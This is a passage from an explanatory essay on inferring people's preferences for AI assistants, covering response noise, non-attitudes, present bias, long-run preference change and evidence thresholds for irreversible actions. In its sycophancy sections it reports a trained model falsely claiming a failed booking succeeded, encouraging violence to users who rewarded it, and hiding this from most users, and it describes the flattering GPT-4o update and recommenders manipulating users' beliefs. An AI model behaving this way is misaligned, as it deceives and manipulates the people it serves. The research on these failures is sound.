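Neither method would have corrected the grant advice, because the table already assumed a perfectly representative sample. Full guidance would win only if low-income students supplied more than half of the comparisons. Giving a fifth of users more than half of the votes may be right when they have so much more at stake, but that is a moral judgement, not a statistical correction. To make that judgement, designers need evidence of how much each answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings of value, unlike one fitted to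 comparisons, recovers the average even when context is hidden. But the ratings have to mean the same thing for everyone, otherwise a person who rates every minor inconvenience as severe would gain influence.

Fitting a separate model to each group avoids this problem when each person can have a different outcome. The chatbot can explain the grant only to the students who need it, provided it knows who they are. But each model then has less data. Splitting the same comparisons evenly among ten groups makes the error in each about three times as large, though using data from the other groups through a hierarchical prior recovers some of the lost accuracy.

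Using a separate model for each group also requires choosing the right groups. Zhang and colleagues found people with every combination of values in all five countries, so one model per country would misjudge many users. And having separate models does not settle a decision that applies to everyone, such as where a town should build its only hospital.

### When a narrow sample is enough

Sometimes the people observed are the only people affected. When an assistant orders lunch for one person, that person is the whole population, so the sampled fraction f is 1 and Meng's formula gives an error of zero. A short record may still misrepresent that person, even though it leaves no one out. Similarly, a chess club can set its opening hours based on its members' choices without surveying the rest of the town.

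A few specialists may also be enough when everyone wants the same thing and the only question is how to achieve it. Ten experienced translators can judge on behalf of thousands of readers which of two translations is more accurate, because disagreements between the translators are mostly errors of judgement. They would be a poor sample for deciding whether to soften an insult in the original, because readers want different things from a translation.

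Whether a sample is broad enough therefore depends on the action. The calendar assistant can learn how to word a reply to an invitation from its owner alone. But blocking out the owner's evenings for work affects whoever then has to collect the children, and a move abroad affects the whole family, so the owner's record is not enough for those decisions.

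## Whether people give the same answer twice

Even when an assistant has a record of the right person, that person might have chosen differently on another day. The calculations so far have treated a recorded choice as evidence of a preference that existed before the choice and lasted after it. But someone who has never thought about moving abroad can still say yes or no when asked, and a system that records only the answer cannot distinguish that answer from an opinion held for years.

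### Answers without an opinion behind them

A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who studied American surveys that put the same questions to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he found that answers on some issues changed so much that people seemed to be responding almost at random. He suggested that some people had real opinions that never changed and the rest were guessing. He called the guesses "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

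Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will repeat their answer half the time. So if 20% of people change their answer between two surveys, and everyone with a real opinion sticks to it, about 40% were guessing.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace this idea to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people do not already have a complete ranking of their options. They build a preference from whatever considerations come to mind, so a question's wording can change the answer. For example, people may choose differently if told that 90% of patients survive an operation than if told that 10% die. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information, because it shows which considerations matter to the person once they think of them.

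### Repeating the same choice between patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often people change their answers by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and each patient had eight features, such as the years of life they would gain and how much they drank before diagnosis. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

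For each repeated comparison, the researchers identified the patient a participant chose more often and counted the participant's answers for the other patient. On average, these made up 6–20% of answers, depending on the comparison. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when the features were evenly split.

A figure of 20% is closer to guessing than it looks. The measure counts whichever answer a person gives less often, so someone who flipped a coin every time would average about 34% over six showings and 38% over ten, rather than 50%. If everyone either had a fixed answer or guessed at random, a figure of 20% would mean that more than half of them were guessing.

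The study builds on a smaller one, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which ran for ten sessions. In the larger of its two experiments, 52 participants were over 99% consistent on three easy comparisons. On three divisive ones, 12–14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. Few of these seem to have been misclicks, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain them either, because people took longer over these answers than over their usual ones.

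People changed their answers most often when a model fitted to their choices gave the two patients nearly equal scores. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would care which of them was chosen, even if the people choosing were indifferent and either choice was consistent with what they wanted. Answers to these close comparisons are often the least reliable, even though they are the ones a system can learn most from.

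### Noise or a new way of deciding

Suppose two participants see the same comparison twice in each of five sessions:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | A, B | B, A | A, B | A, A | B, A |
| Second participant | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B |

Both participants chose patient A six times out of ten, so they get the same consistency score. But the first participant's answers look like noise, and the second seems to have changed their mind after the third session.

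Keswani and colleagues used a second measure to look for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, then compared the predictions of that participant's models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The more the predictions agreed, after allowing for chance, the more likely the person was still deciding in the same way. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, which noise alone would not explain.

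The researchers then divided participants at the midpoint of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated questions | Fitted model | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
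| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Kept changing how much each feature counted |

To see how this affected prediction, the researchers trained a neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Compared with the first group, its error rate was about 5 percentage points higher for the two middle groups, which had either unsteady answers or an unsteady model, and 16 points higher for the last group, which had both. When a network trained on one session predicted answers in later ones, its errors for the last group increased with time in three of four tests.

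These measures do not fully separate noise from change. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary from session to session even if the person's way of deciding stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much variation to expect by simulating participants who followed one fixed rule. Models of the same simulated participant from different sessions agreed on 89% of comparisons. Models of the same real person agreed on 80%, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. The simulated participants never misapplied their rule, so the gap between 89% and 80% could come from noise in real people's answers, a changed rule or both.

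Some prediction error is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and departs from it at random, no system can correctly predict more than 80% of their answers on average, even with complete information about what they want.

A clear change in people's answers also does not show which answer a system should follow. People who came to rely on one feature may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. The choices alone cannot show which happened, but people's explanations might. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about similar choices for a separate study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Four of them changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons. One had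 said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then realised that it might indicate their quality of life after the transplant. Without that explanation, the change would look like an inconsistency in a record of choices.

### Sorting inconsistent answers

Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting the feedback used to train chatbots into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | Typical sign | What to do with it |
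|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Ratings swing widely when there is little to have a preference about | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The answer changes with the wording | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | An obvious failure gets a high rating, as if the rater had misread it | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The answer stays the same across times and wordings | Use it for training |

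They suggest four tests: repeat the question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, and ask other questions about the same value.

In PRISM, one of the preference datasets described earlier, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. These figures do not measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings. They also relied on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange.

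A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Two of the requests asked, in different words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One averaged 80 points and the other 65, and almost a quarter of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping inconsistent raters from this dataset flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. In their simulations with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 when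 they used only the less consistent half. Those 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the reported 18.6% may combine the two. If so, dropping the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random selections of prompts, without using repeated questions. Someone who rated every self-harm prompt at 100 would count as consistent, while someone who gave a request for safety advice 10 and a request for dangerous instructions 90 could count as inconsistent, despite having good reason to rate them differently. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but weak evidence that the dropped ratings were meaningless.

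### When noise averages out

Noise matters little in a large dataset if the errors are independent slips around a steady preference, because such errors tend to cancel out. If someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers will match it 99.4% of the time. The Boltzmann model already allows for slips of this kind.

Non-attitudes are harder to average away. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers, A and B. Only 300 have an opinion, and 70% of those prefer A. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn, depending on what the other 700 do.

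| The 700 people without an opinion | Share choosing A | Estimated reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Do not answer | 70% | 0.85 |
| Flip a coin | 56% | 0.24 |
| Choose B 60% of the time because it is longer | 49% | −0.04 |

Coin-flip answers leave A ahead but shrink the measured gap by more than two-thirds. The size of the gap matters when a system has to decide how much risk to take to get A. In the last row, the answers of people without an opinion reverse the result, and adding more raters of the same kind would not correct this. The reactor requests have a similar problem, since collecting more ratings of one wording would not remove the effect of that wording.

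Averaging can also hide a change of mind. In the earlier example, the second participant chose A 60% of the time, which describes neither their earlier view nor their later one. An assistant also can't average when it has only one answer, as may be the case for a decision about moving abroad.

### Preferences and values

Even perfectly consistent answers could be the wrong thing to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are not the same as values, because people construct preferences from their values and reasons. Two people might both turn down a job abroad, one to care for a parent and the other because they dislike the climate. If the employer then offers the same job in a country with better weather, only the second person might accept, and no one could predict that from the two refusals alone.

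One answer is to treat values as features of the reward function, with separate weights for family, comfort and so on. A system that learned those weights could predict how both people would respond to the new offer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach has merit but is not enough. A value such as helpfulness is hard to reduce to a feature, because judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do. Some values may also have no common scale. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom might prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good.

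Someone who cannot say which of two jobs in different countries is better might give different answers on different days, and a Boltzmann model would then assign the jobs nearly equal value. Philosophers test whether two options really are equal by slightly improving one. If the jobs are equal, a small pay rise in one should make the person prefer it. If the person still cannot say which is better, a single number for each job does not describe what they want.

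The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can be adequate when a system has a limited job and people are willing to weigh the relevant values against each other. An assistant choosing a restaurant, for example, can reasonably weigh price against distance. The objection is much stronger when an assistant applies "career first" to a decision about whether to emigrate.

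### What asking again can add

Suppose the assistant asks its owner whether they would take a job abroad. It initially considers it equally likely that the owner has a settled view, which they would state correctly 95% of the time, or has no view and would answer at random. One answer doesn't change these odds. If the owner gives the same answer a few days later, the probability that they have a settled view rises from 50% to 64%, but if they give a different one, it falls to 16%. Five matching answers in all would raise it to 93%.

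This calculation assumes that the person is not just remembering what they said last time, so it helps to wait before asking again, reword the question and change the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 ratings would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. An assistant could not ask its owner that many serious questions twice, but it could repeat the one its action depends on. Boerstler and colleagues think asking once can be enough when the answer is clear or a mistake would matter little, as in choosing between fruit and a candy bar, but not for something as serious as who gets a kidney.

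Repeating a question will not reveal that someone consistently misunderstands it. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may repeat their own answers every time. Giving the same answer over two weeks also doesn't establish what someone will want in ten years.

When an answer changes, asking why may be more useful than asking the same question a third time. If someone says yes to a job on Monday and no on Thursday, a third answer would only break the tie, while asking why might reveal that their partner was offered a promotion on Wednesday.

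## From a short record to long-run preferences

Most preference data have a very short observation window, which is the stretch of time a record covers. A chatbot user clicks thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, and the calendar assistant has only five evenings of data on its owner. A move abroad or the sale of a house can affect someone for decades, so a short window can mislead a system even about a person whose answers are the same every day.

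### Plans that a short record cuts off

People often do unpleasant things for a benefit that comes much later. Suppose someone hates accountancy but studies it for 300 evenings, then takes an exam that qualifies them for a job they want. If the record ends before the exam, it will look as if they either enjoy accountancy or are making a mistake by studying it.

Even a complete record might not correct this. A system that infers that the person enjoys studying predicts 300 of the 301 days correctly. A system with the right explanation can predict only one more day correctly, and it could easily lose that advantage by misestimating how often the person takes an evening off. Choosing the reward function that best predicts behaviour could therefore select the wrong one. The mistake would matter if an employer offered to waive the exam, because the first system would advise the person to keep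 studying.

Developers usually have snapshots of many people instead of long records of a few. Snapshots show how a population's average moves but not how individuals change. Suppose a company surveys a new sample of customers every year, and the share who put career first falls from 50% to 45%. It could be that 5% of customers stopped putting career first and none started, or that 25% stopped and 20% started, in which case nearly half changed their minds. The company would have to survey the same customers each year to know which happened.

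### Present bias and projection bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Economists usually describe it with the beta-delta model:

value now = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's reward, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The ordinary daily discount factor δ is close to 1, while β reduces the weight of every reward after today's. When β = 1, there is no present bias. These β and δ are different from the β of the Boltzmann model and the δ of the error bounds.

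Suppose that clearing the inbox gives someone 6 points of relief the same evening, and an evening with the family gives them 10 points, which they feel over the following days. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, their choice for Thursday depends on when they make it:

| When the person decides | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|
| On Thursday evening | 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| On the Sunday before | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

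An assistant that observes the person's evenings will infer that they prefer work, while one that reads the plans they make on Sundays will infer that they prefer family. Someone with no present bias who valued work at 6 and family at 5 would also choose work on Thursday evenings. Seeing more evenings therefore wouldn't help the assistant distinguish the two cases, but seeing choices made in advance would.

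Present bias also explains why people put off things they care about. Suppose a tax return takes 4 points of effort and brings a later benefit of 10, with a very small penalty for each day's delay. With β = 0.5, doing it today is worth −4 + 5 = 1 point, and doing it tomorrow seems to be worth about 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3. If the person believes every day that they will do it tomorrow, they will wait until the deadline, when the choice is between 1 point and nothing. Without present bias, they would have done it on the first day. A system that assumes no present bias and watches for eight of the nine days before the deadline will become confident that the person doesn't think the benefit is worth the effort.

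Projection bias is the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. A common model treats the predicted value of an option as a weighted average of its actual future value and its value to the person in their current state. Suppose an accountant values their job at −10 points a week in the last week of the tax year and 6 in an ordinary week. With equal weights, the accountant will predict during that last week that ordinary weeks will be worth −2, and might resign from a job that suits them for most of the year.

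Asking people to decide in advance therefore corrects for one bias but not the other. No immediate reward tempts the accountant when they think about next year, but their answer still depends on which week the assistant asks. An assistant that asked again in July would have a better idea of whether to send the resignation letter.

### How much people expect to change

People's own forecasts of what they will want are weak evidence too. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life.

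The pattern held for personality, for the importance of ten basic values such as security and success, and for favourites such as food, hobbies and best friends. For values and favourites, it was weaker among older people but still present in the over-50s. In a further test with 170 people, some would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay an average of $80 to see, within a week, the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

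Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did have such data for personality, from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the actual change between the two tests was 0.52. Remembered change in the main study was almost the same, at 0.51, while predicted change was 0.65, meaning that people expected to change less.

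That is a partial answer, because the main study recruited through the website of a French television show and used a different questionnaire. Two real tests ten years apart also differ partly because people answer inconsistently from one sitting to another, so 0.52 overstates how much the Americans had changed. There was no such check for values, which matter most here.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg also objected, as Berreby reported on the website Big Think, that people can expect to change without being able to say how. If each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, the best guess for each is "the same", even though about two of the five will probably change. Five such guesses are rational, but they look like a denial of change. This is a strong objection to the results on favourites. It does not apply to a follow-up in which 1,163 people rated how much they had changed,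 or would change, as a person. That study also found the illusion.

The evidence suggests that people foresee some change in their preferences, but probably not enough. If an owner tells the assistant that they will still want to live abroad in ten years, the assistant should be less sure of this than the owner is.

### When the system changes the preferences it measures

The system itself may cause some of the change in people's preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a stranger, regardless of which they had asked for. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

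They also analysed a 28-day experiment with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and fell slightly among those assigned impersonal ones. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the conversations probably caused the difference, although the study recorded what people said they would do, not whom they later turned to.

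A company that counted the extra demand as evidence of what its users had wanted all along would be measuring its own influence. It might also be wrong about whether they enjoy the product. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model to be friendlier and more personal, or colder and more formal, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the formal ones had risen.

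Attachment, however, grew. People were sadder at the end of conversations with the friendly versions, increasingly so over the month, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the month of use did not discernibly improve their mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like friendly behaviour in the long run.

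A system that learns to maximise approval may come to influence people without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommendation system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see the first one, so it gives him a reward of -100 points, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100 points. If the system adds up Bob's rewards according to his values at each step, the gains from converting him outweigh the initial loss from the third step onward.

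One suggested remedy is to have the system plan only a short way ahead. This would protect Bob, because a system that plans one step ahead counts only the loss of 100. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and reduces the reader's trust only later, so the same system would always choose clickbait. Carroll and colleagues therefore found no planning horizon that removes every incentive to influence people.

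*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline way of behaving. Applying the limit requires an estimate of what the person would have come to want under that baseline, which nobody can observe. Personalised assistants usually make a cruder assumption. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, they take the user's currently inferred preferences as the target and make no allowance for change.

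### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to earn an immediate thumbs-up from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). When a flight booking failed, the model learned to report that it had succeeded, since the user could not see the error before giving feedback. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage violence and drug use in users who rewarded this. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else normal advice, which makes the problem hard to find in a sample of ordinary conversations.

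A milder version reached the public in spring 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

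OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI said it had missed the problem because none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy and the user trial did not measure the right things. It had also not realised how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with the model change over time.

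We can't tell from this case how much of the damage the clicks caused, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. But the user trial is still a clear example of evidence that was accurate about what users preferred in the moment but misleading about their preferences over any longer period.

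A longer trial might have found more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. No rating of a single answer would reveal the harm described in the title.

### Asking people once they know the consequences

One remedy is to ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. Their method, hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An assistant that falsely promises 8K gets a good rating if the shopper rates it immediately, but a bad one if the simulation first shows the shopper that the television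 they bought isn't 8K.

Researchers trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight, using a language model in place of human raters. They then tested both on 200 people, who had to buy products that met a given specification.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
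| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

Nobody could have worked out from the first row which assistant was better. The method works even if the simulation makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes do not depend on what the assistant said, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. That condition is easy to meet for a television, because the outcome depends on a specification that someone can look up, but nobody can yet simulate ten years of living abroad well enough for a person to rate them.

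Rating in hindsight also corrects only mistaken expectations. Liang and colleagues assume the shopper's preferences stay fixed, so the later rating applies the same standard with better information. But Bob would rate the recommendation system highly in hindsight because he would be a conspiracy theorist by then.

### Return visits and early signs

A system can also look for lasting value in behaviour it already records. Platforms tend to count clicks and viewing time, so they may mistake overconsumption for enjoyment, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the timing of return visits. In its model, every visit makes a return more likely, through an impulsive pull that fades quickly and the slower-fading effect of having found something useful.

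If the impulsive pull halves every day and the effect of usefulness halves every 30 days, then after a week less than 1% of the pull remains, compared with 85% of the usefulness effect. Return visits within hours therefore reflect both effects, while those after a week mostly reflect usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the two effects can be separated given enough visits, and they separated them in synthetic data.

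The method depends on the assumption that impulse fades faster than usefulness, and the model explicitly leaves out long-term addiction. Kirk and colleagues found that people wanted to return to AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, which is a reason to doubt the assumption for chatbots. Return visits are probably a better guide to how useful someone finds a news site than to whether a chatbot companion is good for them.

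A more general statistical approach uses a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Researchers use old data to estimate how the two are related, then predict the later outcome of something new from its early results. Suppose that, among past users of a chatbot, each extra point of satisfaction in the first month went with an extra half point after five years. If a new version raises first-month satisfaction by two points, researchers would predict a gain of one point after five years.

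This requires that the old relationship hold for the new version and that the version affect the later outcome only through the early measurement. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated the second condition precisely. Once the early measurement, or surrogate, is known, knowing which treatment someone received should not improve the prediction of the later outcome.

A famous case from medicine shows how a surrogate can fail. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but made patients more likely to die. Early satisfaction could fail in the same way. Flattery might raise the two-point score without the useful advice that used to produce high scores, and the five-year prediction would then be worthless.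 The risk is greatest when developers train a system on the surrogate itself, because training reinforces whatever raises it. Using a surrogate also requires data from people whom researchers have already followed for the full five years.

### The present self and the later self

All these repairs assume that someone has decided which later outcome counts. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Better data about Alice would not settle which request the assistant should follow.

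The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a more serious case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, but in middle age he does ask. Parfit thought that the links between a person's earlier and later selves are a matter of degree, and that after enough change the later self is in some ways like another person. The wife might then reasonably think that the older man cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

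There is a good case for following the present self's preferences. Only the present self can give consent, and its preferences can't result from influence the system has yet to exert. But following them strictly can harm the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate, and then keep him there.

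The later self has more experience and lives with the result. Many people would want an assistant to give weight to the relief they will feel at having stuck with a degree or left a bad relationship. But a later self may approve of a change simply because it altered their standards, as in Bob's case.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), doubts that people can make some of these choices by comparing how the outcomes would feel. Before having a child, she argues, a person cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, and parenthood may also change what they care about most. Approval from parents is not enough to decide the question, since the experience changed them too. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. Her critics reply that other people's reports are still useful evidence, as they are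 for most decisions. If 90% of people who moved abroad say they are glad they did, the assistant has a reason to mention the option, but the figure doesn't show whether this person wants to become someone who would agree with them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose evaluation a system should maximise, and found a flaw in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
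|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| The person at the start | Holds them to goals they may outgrow |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
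| The person right now, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One version of the person chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Much of the disagreement is about which influences are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also describe a change that most people would welcome. A student who resents the first music lessons and later loves them might have exactly the same rewards, so we can't distinguish education from manipulation using those numbers alone. Someone has to judge how the change came about, for example whether the system deceived the person and whether they could have refused.

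The last rule in the table avoids that judgement by requiring every version of the person to agree. It would probably allow the assistant to find its owner a language course, which they could enjoy whether or not they emigrate. It would rule out arranging the move if any future version of the owner would rather have stayed.

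## How stakes and irreversibility raise the evidence needed

Decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability, whereas a rule that lets any future self block a move abroad ignores how unlikely that self may be. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. A photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday and can take pictures there only in fine weather. The decision depends on the chance of rain, but also on how much a good day would earn and a wasted trip would cost.

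### The evidence threshold

Suppose an action brings a gain of G if the system is right about what the person wants and a loss of L if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the system is right, the action is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p > L / (L + G)

After five working evenings, the calendar assistant gave hypothesis A, that its owner puts career first, a probability of 88%. For declining this week's invitations, the harm from a wrong guess is about equal to the benefit from a correct one. Setting the gain G and the loss L to 1 gives a threshold of 50%, so the assistant can go ahead.

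Accepting a permanent posting abroad requires more evidence. Suppose accepting gains 10 points if the owner puts career first and loses 200 if they care equally about family (hypothesis B). The probability that the owner puts career first must then exceed 200/210, or 95.2%, for accepting to be worthwhile. Accepting at 88% would lose 14 points on average. Seven working evenings in a row would raise the probability to 94.5% and eight to 96.2%, so the assistant needs to see eight.

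The system also has to estimate G and L, and comparisons measure strong preferences poorly. If it is unsure of L, it should use the average, which can depend mostly on the worst case. A 10% chance of losing 2,000 points, with no loss otherwise, gives the same threshold as a guaranteed loss of 200 points.

The table keeps the gain at 10 and varies the loss:

| Loss if wrong | Probability needed | Working evenings in a row |
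|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 200 | 95.2% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 99.5% | 14 |
| 20,000 | 99.95% | 19 |

In the last row, risking a mistake a hundred times as bad as the posting would require only eleven more evenings of evidence, which seems too few. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that A and B are the only possible explanations.

### A week with a deadline

Suppose there is a third explanation, hypothesis C. The owner cares equally about career and family, as in B, but has a deadline this week and so works on 90% of its evenings, just as they would under A. The assistant starts with probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. After n working evenings, the probability of A is

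0.4 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.4 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ) = 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (2/3)ⁿ)

| Working evenings before the deadline | A: career first | B: equal | C: equal, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 8% | 31% |
| 8 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| 20 | 67% | under 0.1% | 33% |

The evenings rule out B but cannot separate A from C, because both predict the same behaviour. A started out twice as likely as C and stays twice as likely, so its probability cannot exceed two thirds, even if the deadline period lasts for months. To reach the 95.2% needed for the posting, the assistant would have had to start with a probability for C below 2%, which no evening from that week could justify.

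Other kinds of evidence could help quickly. If the owner's calendar shows that there is no deadline, C drops out, A returns to 88%, and three more working evenings are enough. If the calendar doesn't settle the question, the assistant can watch an ordinary week, when someone described by C would work on only 60% of evenings. Seven working evenings from ordinary weeks, added to the original five, would raise A to 96%. Twelve evenings from two kinds of week can therefore justify an action that would remain unjustified after a thousand evenings from one kind. An employer who checks every night who is online would still explain all twelve, and ruling that out would require another kind of evidence, such as what the owner did in a previous job.

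The case for declining this week's invitations, by contrast, gets stronger. Someone with a deadline needs the evenings too, so declining is right whether A or C explains why the owner is working. Together, A and C have a probability of 92%.

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, gave an extreme example of redundant observations. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, the first toss shows which, and the next thousand add no information. He also warned against assuming that a frequency is stable just because it is based on a lot of data.

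### What waiting is worth

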